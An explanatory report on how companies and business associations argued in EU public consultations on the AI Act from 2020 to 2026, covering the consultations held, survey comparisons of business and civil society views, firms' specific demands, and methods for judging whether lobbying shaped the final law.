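# How companies argued for softer rules in public consultations on the EU AI Act

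## What did the EU ask companies about, and when?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a small number of uses of AI, attaches conditions to a larger number, and sets duties for developers of the models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began asking the public how to regulate AI in February 2020, more than a year before it published a draft. It was still holding consultations in the summer of 2026, mostly about how to interpret the finished law. Companies and their trade associations sent many submissions, as written replies to these consultations are called. The Commission publishes many of them, so there is a fairly full record of what companies and their associations wanted.

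### How an EU law comes about

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. It published its first draft of the AI Act, the 2021 proposal, on 21 April 2021, along with its *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study of the options and their costs. The draft then went to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. The Council settled its own version in December 2022, and Parliament did so in June 2023. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a single text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament and the Council both approved it, and the regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

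An amendment has to go through the same steps, as the European Commission noted in the memorandum to its Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed this amendment to the AI Act in November 2025, and it has been in force since July 2026.

The Commission consults the public before it drafts a law, then takes comments on the published draft for some weeks. Once the law exists, it consults again on the guidelines and codes that explain it. There is no public consultation on the text negotiated in a trilogue, so a company that wants to change a clause at that point has to contact members of Parliament or national ministries directly. The submissions therefore record what companies asked of the Commission much better than what they asked of anyone else.

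### What the Act contains

The Act does not apply to software that falls outside its definition of an AI system, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) starts with that definition. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It may adapt after release, but does not have to.

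The AI Act's duties fall mainly on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 25, the bank may take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose tool for a high-risk use.

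The Act bans some practices outright. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank wrote for the Commission, covers each in turn: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, indiscriminate scraping of facial images, and certain uses of emotion recognition and biometric identification. Most of these bans have conditions or exceptions, and companies had many questions about exactly what was banned.

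High-risk systems take up the largest part of the Act. A system can land in this class by either of two routes:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law already covers, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale (Article 6(1) and Annex I).
- Its intended use appears on a list in Annex III. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

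A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider first judges whether the exemption applies, and national authorities supervise that judgement.

Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, robustness and human oversight. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. Providers must also run a quality management system and put each system through a conformity assessment before sale, according to the consultation text reproduced in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* by AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, with no outside body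 involved. Deployers have fewer obligations, chiefly to use the system correctly, keep a person in charge of it and monitor its performance.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

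The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Providers of these models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply.

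The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

### The consultations, 2020 to 2026

The Commission had gathered opinions on AI before it considered a law. In 2018 it set up a group of 52 experts, who revised their ethics guidelines in response to more than 500 submissions, according to the European Commission's impact assessment. It asked the public about regulation itself in the 2020 White Paper consultation, which set out options for a law before one was drafted. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports the results. The questionnaire had sections on support for research and business, on regulation,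 and on safety and liability. The regulation section, which matters most for what followed, asked whether existing law was enough, whether compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses, and who should check compliance.

That summer the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short paper announcing what it was considering. Agence Europe (2020), a Brussels news service, described its four options, which ranged from leaving the law unchanged to setting binding criteria for every application. The full impact assessment of 2021 covered a similar range: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, mandatory requirements for high-risk uses only, and mandatory requirements for all uses. The Commission chose the high-risk option and added voluntary codes of conduct for other uses. It then took comments on the draft until August 2021. JD Supra, a legal news site,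 reports how many it received.

Nearly three years passed before the next consultation on the Act. In that time Parliament and the Council added rules on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal did not contain. The Commission therefore first asked the public about those models in July 2024, when the duties were already law and only the details were open. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) lists transparency, copyright, and the assessment and mitigation of risk among the main subjects of the Code of Practice. In April 2025 the Commission held a further consultation on what counts as a general-purpose model, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Commission seeks stakeholder contributions to shape guidelines on GPAI models* (2025).

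The remaining consultations on the finished Act were also about how to explain it. The European Commission (2024) gave respondents four weeks, in English only, to comment on the definition of an AI system and on the bans. In 2025 it asked for practical examples and points needing clarification on high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened a consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice* (2025) announced a consultation on Article 50, with a code on labelling AI-generated content to follow. The first draft of that code (European Commission, 2025) gives the number of submissions. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems and Article 50 and asked for comments on the wording. *Stakeholder consultation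 on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) is the form for the high-risk draft, as filled in by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association.

The Commission's guidelines matter even though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A provider deciding whether its product is high-risk will read their examples long before any court rules on the question, and so will the authority that supervises the provider.

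The simplification exercises of 2025 differ from the rest because they reopened the law itself.

| Open | What the Commission asked | Replies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February to 14 June 2020 | White Paper: does AI need new law, for which uses, and with what checks? | 1,215 questionnaires; slightly more than 400 position papers | European Commission |
| 23 July to 10 September 2020 | Early impact assessment: which of four options, from no change to binding rules for all AI? | More than 130 | Agence Europe; European Commission |
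| Until 6 August 2021 | Comments on the 2021 proposal | 304 | JD Supra |
| 30 July to September 2024 | General-purpose models: what should go into the Code of Practice and the summary of training data? | Almost 430 | European Commission |
| 13 November to 11 December 2024 | What is an AI system, and what exactly do the bans cover? | About 383 | European Commission; CEPS |
| From 22 April 2025 | What is a general-purpose model, and when is it on the market? | No count traced | Hogan Lovells |
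| 9 April to 20 July 2025 | Three consultations on AI uptake, cybersecurity and data, each with questions on simplifying the rules | 718 in all | European Commission |
| 6 June to 18 July 2025 | Which systems are high-risk, and what do their providers and deployers have to do? | No count traced | Digital Policy Alert |
| 4 September to 9 October 2025 | Article 50: how should people learn that they face AI or AI-made content? | 187 | European Commission |
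| 16 September to 14 October 2025 | Call for evidence on simplifying digital law, including the AI Act | 513 | European Commission |
| 8 May to 3 June 2026 | Are the draft guidelines on Article 50 clear? | No count traced | European Commission |
| 19 May to 23 July 2026 | Are the draft guidelines on high-risk systems clear and complete? | No count traced | BSA |

Some accounts give "over 1250" replies to the White Paper. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) explains that this total includes position papers submitted on their own. For the consultation on definitions and bans, the Maltese data protection authority gives "nearly 400 replies" in IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025). CEPS reports 72 German replies as 18.8% of the total, which works out at 383. The closing date of the last consultation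 moved. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft guidelines* (2026) gives 23 June, while the consultation form lists a period of five weeks but a closing date of 23 July, which would make it nine weeks. BSA filed on 15 July, so the later date evidently applied.

### Questionnaires, position papers and calls for evidence

A closed questionnaire offers fixed answers. In 2020 the Commission asked whether existing EU legislation could deal with people's concerns about AI, and respondents could choose between "fully sufficient", "may have some gaps", a need for new legislation, "other" and no opinion. Such answers are easy to count, but it is also easy to read too much into them. The Commission calculated most of its percentages only from participants who answered the question. For example, it reported that 59% supported its proposed way of defining high-risk AI,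 and disclosed that only 449 of the 1,215 participants had answered that question. The supporters therefore numbered about 265, or 22% of all participants.

In a position paper, the sender chooses the subjects, order and length. Position papers are by far the better source for what a company wanted and why, but their contents are hard to tally. The Commission's summary of the 2020 papers uses words like "some" and "many" instead of counts.

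The recent forms fall between the two. The 2026 questionnaire on high-risk systems has boxes for yes, no and not applicable, a field for the number of the paragraph at issue, and a space of 500 characters for the complaint. Other spaces allow 1,500 or 2,500 characters. This format steers respondents towards edits of single paragraphs and away from objections to the whole text. It can also leave a subject out. This form had no space for the section on transitional dates, so BSA put its request about them in the box on the definition of an AI system.

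In a call for evidence, the Commission describes a plan in a few pages and invites comments and data, with no set questions. Calls for evidence replaced inception impact assessments in 2021. The autumn 2025 call covered a package of digital laws, so its 513 replies cannot all be counted as opinions on the AI Act.

The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law, but not to follow the advice it receives. Under its own guidelines on lawmaking, it should also publish the contributions and explain how it used them. It made different commitments in each consultation. On general-purpose models, the European Commission (2024) said the submissions would "form the basis" of the first draft of the Code. For the high-risk consultation of 2025, it promised a summary of the results, according to Inside Global Tech's *The European Commission Opens Public Consultation on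 High-Risk AI Systems* (2025). In the 2026 consultation on Article 50, it warned that it would consider only replies made through the online questionnaire, which ruled out position papers sent by email.

CEPS's analysis of the replies on banned practices appeared in May 2025, three months after the guidelines that drew on those replies. The Commission did no impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. It set out respondents' views in a staff paper and relied mainly on internal analysis.

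The EU also gathered views outside written submissions. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to help draw up the Code of Practice. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of the Act, held workshops on high-risk systems in December 2025, and Commission staff say they had "a large number of bilateral meetings" about simplification that year.

### The arguments companies made

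Companies repeated certain arguments whatever the Commission asked. They said that disclosing how their systems work would give away trade secrets. They said that privacy law made it hard to check for bias, because the checks need special category data, such as data on ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law generally forbids them to process. They also said that human oversight could remove the speed that made automation worthwhile. They called the definition of high-risk AI too broad or too vague, and many wanted self-assessment instead of outside inspection. Developers of general-purpose models argued that they cannot see or control what their customers do with a model, so the customer should bear the duties for a risky use. By 2025 companies were also asking for more time, because the technical standards setting out how to comply did not yet exist.

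## Who answered, and what did companies want?

Everyone who filled in the White Paper questionnaire in 2020 rated the same statements on the same scale, so companies' answers can be compared directly with those of other respondents. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) made this comparison in *AI regulation in the European Union*. They started with 1,216 replies, one more than the Commission counts, and kept 505 after dropping 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Foreign companies with an EU office could stay in, so the Japanese firm Fujitsu appears as a Belgian respondent. Of the 505 replies, 201 came from companies or business associations, about a quarter of which worked in technology.

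CEPS did a similar count for the 2024 consultation on banned practices and the definition of an AI system. Industry sent 47.2% of the replies, with 15.1% from providers, 11.2% from deployers and 20.9% from other industry organisations. Civil society organisations sent 14.1%, academics 10.7% and public authorities 8.1%. Only 5.74%, or about 22 replies, came from people who described themselves as citizens. Small and medium organisations together sent more replies (31.3%) than large ones (24.3%). Information technology was the biggest sector at 15.4%, while manufacturing sent 5% and retail 2.5%.

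CEPS concluded that industry was heavily over-represented and that the results may not reflect the interests of the people AI affects most. That seems right. Few citizens responded, probably because the questionnaire had 88 items, was in English and asked about the limits of a legal definition. The 2020 and 2024 figures do not show that business participation rose, because Tallberg and colleagues excluded private citizens when calculating shares and CEPS did not.

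### How strict a law did companies want?

In 2020 the Commission asked respondents to rate the importance of six concerns about AI, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The concerns were that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it hard for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. Respondents used the same scale to rate the importance of mandatory requirements in six areas: the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety.

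Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six answers, which gave every respondent one score for concern about AI and one for support for strict rules. They then used a regression to predict each group's average score.

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
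| NGOs, including consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business scored lowest in both columns, but its score of 4.18 was still above 4, so companies on average considered mandatory requirements important. They favoured regulation, but less of it than the other groups did. The difference between business and NGOs was 0.54, about the gap that would result if a company agreed with an NGO on three of the six requirements and rated the other three one step lower. The true disagreement may be somewhat larger, because the NGOs were near the top of the scale and could not answer higher than 5.

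A bigger problem with reading these scores as support for strict rules is that the Commission asked how important a rule was, not what it should say. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, told the Commission that strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". A company that agreed with CCIA and wanted the existing liability rules unchanged could still mark "clear liability and safety rules" as very important.

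Data quality is a similar case. In its comments on the 2021 proposal, IBM (2021) said it supported the principles behind the draft but called the requirement that data be "free of errors" impossible to meet. It proposed requiring instead that data be "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards". A company could want this much softer duty and still give data quality a 5.

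In 2020, the European Commission also asked whether AI needed new legislation. Only 19% of business respondents said it did, compared with 46% of civil society respondents and 56% of citizens. The most common business answer, at 42%, was that current legislation "may have some gaps". Many companies must therefore have thought that the requirements mattered but that a new law was unnecessary, presumably because they expected existing law to be enough once its gaps were filled.

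The 460 replies without a name, 38% of the total, are a further weakness because it is impossible to tell whether any companies among them were more hostile to regulation than those that gave their names. Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to organisations that did not take part, some of which may have preferred to lobby in other ways.

Within business, technology firms and their associations were less worried about AI than other companies, by about 0.4 points, though the evidence is fairly weak (p < 0.10) and their answers varied a lot. On support for strict rules, they scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms wanted equally strict rules because a clear law would make their market more predictable. That may be true, but with only about 50 technology respondents,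 a modest difference could easily go undetected.

Tallberg and colleagues also compared countries by the strength of their commercial AI sectors, using an index from 0 to 10 based on 17 indicators, such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. From the bottom of the index to the top, predicted concern among businesses falls from about 4.1 to 3.8, and their support for strict rules from 4.4 to 4.1. Neither drop is large, given that it spans the whole index. The gap between businesses and other respondents also widens as the index rises. The researchers had expected this because they thought companies in strong AI countries had more to gain from a single European market, while NGOs and unions there had already seen more of the harm. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

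The main result is more robust. Business still differed from other respondents when Tallberg and colleagues analysed each question separately, added respondents from outside the EU, or left out Belgium, where many lobby groups have their offices.

### Large and small companies

Large companies differed from small ones about as much as business differed from civil society. In 2020, 41% of small and medium firms told the European Commission that AI needed new legislation, compared with 11% of large companies and 42% of all respondents. On amending the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for harm from defective products, 62% of small and medium firms were in favour, compared with 32% of large companies and 61% of all respondents. On both questions, small and medium firms answered almost exactly like the average respondent, while large companies were much less supportive.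 The two groups were closer on limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk uses, which 53% of small and medium firms and 63% of large companies supported.

Small firms' own answers partly contradicted the associations that spoke on their behalf. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) represents the digital industry in Brussels, and its members range from start-ups to large industrial companies. It told the Commission that small firms already found European regulation a burden and that new AI rules would not build trust among them. It saw "little to no gaps" in safety and liability law. A large minority of the small and medium firms that answered disagreed with it on new legislation, and most disagreed on liability.

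Small and medium-sized firms should not be treated as a single bloc either. *Mining EU consultations through AI*, by Di Porto and colleagues, used software to compare the vocabulary and meaning of 830 replies to the proposals for three digital laws: the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. By both measures, small companies' replies had little in common with those of medium-sized companies in any of the three consultations, although the Commission puts them in one group. Two firms can make the same demand with different examples, so different texts don't necessarily mean disagreement. Still, an official summary that says "small and medium firms want X" may combine two sets of companies that wrote about quite different things.

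The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small information technology firms, wanted rules that were clear but few. In its 2020 reply, described in *Here’s how the European Union can make AI work for SMEs*, the alliance opposed "one-size-fits-all" regulation and asked for a study of the effects on small firms before any law. It wanted clear definitions, no rules open to interpretation and no extensive paperwork. Its members had told it that their main obstacles were access to data and to finance, which are not problems of AI regulation.

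### The requests that recur

Almost everyone in industry wanted a narrower definition of AI. Google complained in May 2020 that the EU's definition was too broad, according to the news site Rappler. After the 2021 proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) made the same complaint, as did seven national AI associations, including those of Germany, France and Poland, in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). IBM gave the example of satellite navigation, which few people would call AI even though it produces outputs that influence its surroundings.

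IBM proposed that the AI Act cover only software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict. That test might well exclude navigation software, but it might also exclude a simple program that ranks job applicants by fixed rules, however much harm the ranking did.

Companies also wanted the Commission to judge risk by each specific use of AI, not by the sector or the technology. CCIA (2020) asked for a "clear and narrow" definition of high risk based on specific uses. DIGITALEUROPE accepted the sector as a starting point, as long as not every use of AI in a sector such as healthcare became high-risk. It also wanted the assessment to consider how likely a harm was and what society would lose by not using AI. IBM objected for the same reason to the 2021 proposal's treatment of all personnel software as high-risk.

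The next request was to rely on existing law. In its 45-page submission, Google wrote that many current laws were broad enough to apply to AI and that any gaps should be filled with rules built on those laws (Foo, 2020, *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones*). It also asked the Commission to keep the current liability framework and warned that mandatory requirements on training data would conflict with privacy and copyright law. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the regulators who already supervised medical devices or vehicles to supervise the AI inside them.

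Companies showed the same preference when they discussed checks before sale. Google's *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* proposed extending existing review procedures to AI, and using self-assessment for the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that no procedure covered. DIGITALEUROPE preferred companies' internal governance to compulsory checks, and wanted any new checks limited to self-assessment of the riskiest products. It suggested a voluntary certificate for a company's development process, so that nobody would have to reassess each new version of a product. CCIA was more accommodating. It supported a mix of checks before and after launch, and objected only to a lengthy and bureaucratic procedure beforehand.

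By 2021 the most contested request concerned who should carry the duties. Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant that buys a text-analysis service. Using the service to find praise in customer reviews carries little risk, but using it to pick out job applicants may affect their fundamental rights. Microsoft often cannot see which use a customer has chosen, so it asked the Commission to add a separate role of "deployer" to the law and to give the main responsibility to whoever is closest to the people affected.

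CCIA (2021) joined nine other associations in a letter that asked for a better split of duties between developers and users. BSA's *AI for Europe* suggested modelling this split on EU privacy law, which separates the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data from the one that processes the data on its behalf. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), also from industry, raised the case of open-source models. It gave the example of a freely available deepfake detector. If the police later adopted the tool, its developer could be left with duties it had neither the knowledge nor the means to fulfil.

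The argument is strong for the purpose of a system, which the customer chooses, but weaker for faults that existed before the customer started using it. A restaurant knows that it is screening job applicants, but it cannot find out what texts Microsoft trained the service on. Microsoft conceded part of this and said suppliers should remain accountable for testing, transparency and their own governance. IBM went further and proposed a clause under which companies that supply software tools, pre-trained models or data to others would not count as providers at all, although it accepted that they should help their customers comply.

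### Where companies disagreed, and where they asked for more

Google and Microsoft replied to the White Paper within weeks of each other, and both praised existing law. But *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (Klynge, 2020), which summarises Microsoft's reply, said that developers should be open about the limits and risks of their systems, and that the law should require this, "at least for high-risk use cases", if they did not do it voluntarily. For uses that existing rules did not cover, Google supported only clear guidance on the care companies should take.

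IBM also asked for rules on some points. *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020), an IBM policy paper published just before the White Paper, called for companies to test AI for bias before and during use, especially where it makes automated decisions or the risk is high. In 2021 IBM supported the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also backed every ban in the draft and said it firmly opposed facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

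That set IBM well apart from most businesses. When the European Commission asked in 2020 about remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that pick faces out of a crowd, only 4% of business respondents wanted a ban. Another 30% would have allowed it in certain cases, 13% saw no need for further rules, and 30% had no opinion.

IBM had little to lose from these positions. It had already announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, so a ban would mostly have affected its competitors. A duty to test for bias would have given customers a reason to buy Watson Studio, a set of IBM development tools that could help them manage the fairness of their models. IBM may still have been sincere, and a rule can be good for both the public and IBM. But a company's support for a rule is better evidence that its views have changed when the rule would hurt its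 own business. A duty to disclose source code would have hurt IBM's, and IBM wanted the Commission to delete the clause that let authorities ask for it, because it feared for its trade secrets.

Companies were also divided, sometimes within a single submission, over whether they wanted flexible rules or precise ones. Microsoft found many of the draft's requirements too prescriptive and asked for rules about outcomes and processes. IBM complained that some of the same requirements were "rather generic", and that no developer could guarantee that a user would "fully understand" a system, as the draft rule on human oversight required. DIGITALEUROPE asked for both broad principles and legal certainty in the same paper. A large company with its own lawyers can probably apply a broad principle and may even prefer one, while a firm of ten people is more likely to want to know exactly what to do.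 This would explain why DIGITAL SME objected to rules open to interpretation.

Technical standards offered a way around this, since the law could stay general while a standard supplied the details. DIGITALEUROPE and IBM both liked the idea and wanted industry to have a large part in it. DIGITALEUROPE asked for standards to grow "bottom-up" from the work of AI developers, and IBM wanted the Commission to write its own specifications only if a standard had proved inadequate. Standards take time, and IBM said companies and inspection bodies would need more than the 24 months the draft allowed.

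There was less agreement on who should enforce the law. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep the many existing sector regulators and coordinate them at EU level, which would suit a manufacturer that already deals with one of them. IBM, which sells to every sector, objected that the draft provided for an authority in each country but no single point of contact.

DIGITAL SME, whose members build products in the same markets as Google, Microsoft and IBM, argued that the White Paper had overlooked a high risk: advanced AI could let a single company or government predict trends so well that nobody else could compete with it. The large technology companies made no similar point in their replies.

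## How can one tell whether a submission changed the law?

The AI Act includes the "deployer" role that Microsoft asked for in 2021, but little of the shift in responsibility away from providers that Microsoft wanted with it. Microsoft's submission therefore looks successful if one compares vocabulary, but mostly unsuccessful if one compares duties. Neither comparison shows whether the submission influenced what the legislators wrote.

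The political scientist Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Showing that a company had influence would therefore require knowing what the law would have said if the company had sent nothing, which nobody can observe. A match between a company's request and the law is easy to observe, but it can have several other causes.

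### Other reasons for a match

Several bodies often ask for the same change. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) reports that much of industry wanted a narrower definition of AI, and that the US government also called the definition too broad in a September 2022 paper for the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. The Council narrowed the definition that December. It would probably have done so even if any one of these bodies had kept quiet, so it makes little sense to ask whose submission caused the change.

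Requests from separate organisations are not always independent, though. In September 2022 BSA promoted a letter against the proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The secretary general of DIGITAL SME told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in its network to sign, and that DIGITAL SME had advised them not to. Allied for Startups, an advocacy network whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. *Innovation or irrelevance*, the Dutch research group SOMO's account of technology lobbying, reports that the network denies that sponsors influence its positions.

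Sometimes a submission supports an idea the Commission already had. The White Paper proposed limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk uses, most large companies supported this in their 2020 replies, and the Act broadly does so. The replies can't have been the source of the idea, but companies could have influenced the Commission in other ways. By Schyns's count, businesses such as Google and IBM supplied nearly half of the experts the Commission appointed in 2018.

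A binding regulation has to state who must do what, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone fails to comply. The AI Act would therefore have assigned responsibilities of some kind whether or not a company's submission asked for "clear responsibilities".

Officials may also protect a large company's interests without hearing from it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. The survey recorded the leaders' own impressions and did not concern AI, but governments have similar reasons to protect important employers and investors when they regulate technology.

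A company hasn't necessarily failed if the final law doesn't match its submission. Dür notes that a group may miss its goal and still prevent an outcome it would have liked even less.

### Scoring demands against the outcome

One common method, preference attainment, measures how close the final law lies to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, place the group's wish and the outcome on a single line and calculate

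$$s = |x - R| - |x - O|$$

Here x is what the group wants, O is the outcome, and R is the "reversion point", where policy would stand if no new law passed. The vertical bars mean distance, regardless of direction. A positive score means that the outcome is closer to what the group wants than policy would have been without a new law.

Take an invented dispute over inspections of high-risk systems, where 0 means no inspection and 10 means that an outside body inspects every system. A company wants 2, a consumer group wants 9, and the law ends up at 4. The scores depend on the starting point:

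| Starting point | Company (wants 2) | Consumer group (wants 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No law, at 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| The Commission's draft, at 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Compared with having no law, the consumer group gained and the company neither gained nor lost, although the law is closer to what the company wanted. Compared with the Commission's draft, the company gained and the consumer group lost. Both rows are correct, but the upper one measures how each side fared in the whole legislative process, and the lower one measures how each fared after the draft came out. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that findings about who succeeds depend on whether the measure includes a reversion point (here, having no law).

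Whether companies succeeded in shaping the AI Act depends heavily on the starting point used for comparison. Few business respondents in 2020 wanted new legislation on AI, so by that measure many companies lost when a law passed. The same companies may have gained a lot between the 2021 proposal and the final text.

Dür and colleagues applied their formula to 70 EU proposals from 2008 to 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials placed firms and interest groups on scales from 0 to 100 for 112 disputed issues. Out of possible scores from −100 to 100, business averaged about −2 and citizen groups about 25. Business did better, at about 24, where Parliament could only give an opinion, and worse on issues that divided interest groups. The AI Act was contentious and Parliament had full powers over it, so on this evidence one would not expect business to do well.

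But 36% of the business actors wanted exactly the reversion point. For them x equals R, so the first term of the formula is zero and the score can't rise above zero, however well they lobby. They could lobby very effectively, keep their losses small, and still get a low score. Dür and colleagues say they measured success, which may be partly due to luck, and not influence.

The method also depends on knowing what a group really wants. If the company in the example writes 0 in its submission as an opening bid, its score measured against having no law drops from 0 to −4, although it gets the same law. Dür adds that issues differ in importance, so a group that wins on only a fifth of them may have won on all those it cared about.

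In a master's thesis, *Data Diplomacy*, Lubinski (2024) applied preference attainment to a related law, the EU's Data Act. Groups whose demands matched public opinion scored higher, while money and the amount of information they supplied mattered less than expected. Lubinski warns that the choice of groups and the coarse scale may have affected this result. Even without those problems, a preference attainment score cannot show how a group got what it wanted.

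### Looking for the same words

Close copying is much better evidence. In 2026 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch, compared EU rules on data centres with industry's submissions. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* accuses the Commission of pasting in an amendment that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE suggested. The final article, quoted in Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, requires authorities to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* reports that this text differs by only a couple of words from industry's request in the public consultation.

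The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that the Commission rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting". Euronews (2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the amendment. A nearly identical sentence is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the text very probably came from the submissions. But Microsoft, DIGITALEUROPE and Video Games Europe all lobbied for the change, and one cannot tell from the wording which of them persuaded the Commission or why it agreed.

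This method will miss any demand that officials rewrote in their own words, which must happen often. Campaigners also compare general messages, and argue in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* that the Commission adopted key lobbying messages in its plans to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. A shared message is weaker evidence than a shared sentence, because many people can hold the same opinion about regulation for their own reasons.

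### A keyword comparison of 326 position papers

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared texts on a much larger scale. Lake started with 440 position papers from the White Paper consultation and kept 326, dropping those that were very short or not in English, including a German one from the Austrian trade union federation.

A program then checked every sentence against a list of keywords. Sentences containing "fundamental rights" went under that theme, and those containing "certification" went under standards. Firmer demands were given more weight, and a sentence that matched several rules kept only the one with the highest weight. Lake writes that about 9% of sentences matched on average, but a table in the thesis's appendix shows that 51% of sentences in the median paper matched nothing, so nearly half did match. Lake does not reconcile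 the two figures. At 9%, the profile of a typical 78-sentence paper would be based on about seven sentences.

The matches gave each paper a profile, meaning the share of its attention that went to each theme. A clustering algorithm sorted papers with similar profiles into six groups:

- technical governance, the largest, which concentrated on standards, certification and risk assessment
- fundamental rights
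- innovation and competitiveness
- general or mixed governance
- industry, concerned with proportionate rules, legal certainty and workable compliance
- medical and sectoral safety

The clusters are named for their themes, not their senders. Companies and their associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the "industry-oriented" cluster, but companies were also prominent in the technical governance cluster, and about 15% of the rights cluster came from business. A result for the "industry-oriented" cluster therefore includes some papers from other senders and leaves out some from companies.

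Lake ran the same keywords over the White Paper and the 2024 Act and compared them with each cluster, using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two texts divide their attention between themes in the same proportions and 0 when they share no theme. The clusters resembled the Act less than they had resembled the White Paper. Technical governance lost the least alignment, the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented clusters lost the most, and the rights cluster came in between. (One caption describes negative numbers as closer alignment with the Act. Since Lake subtracts the similarity to the White Paper from the similarity to the Act, a negative number has to mean a loss, as the main text has it.)

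Lake concludes that demands survive the legal process if officials can turn them into duties and procedures, while broad visions of ethics or innovation fade, whoever holds them. Lake presents this filtering by type of idea as an alternative to "lobbying capture".

Keywords can identify the subject of a sentence but not the writer's opinion about it. The biometrics company IDEMIA wanted citizens to hear about the benefits of facial recognition, and its sentence was classified under biometrics and surveillance, as a warning about the same technology could be. The trade association CompTIA complained that a proposal would create a backlog at testing centres, and this was counted as attention to testing. Another sentence was classified under markets and competitiveness because it mentioned the Catalan Competition Authority.

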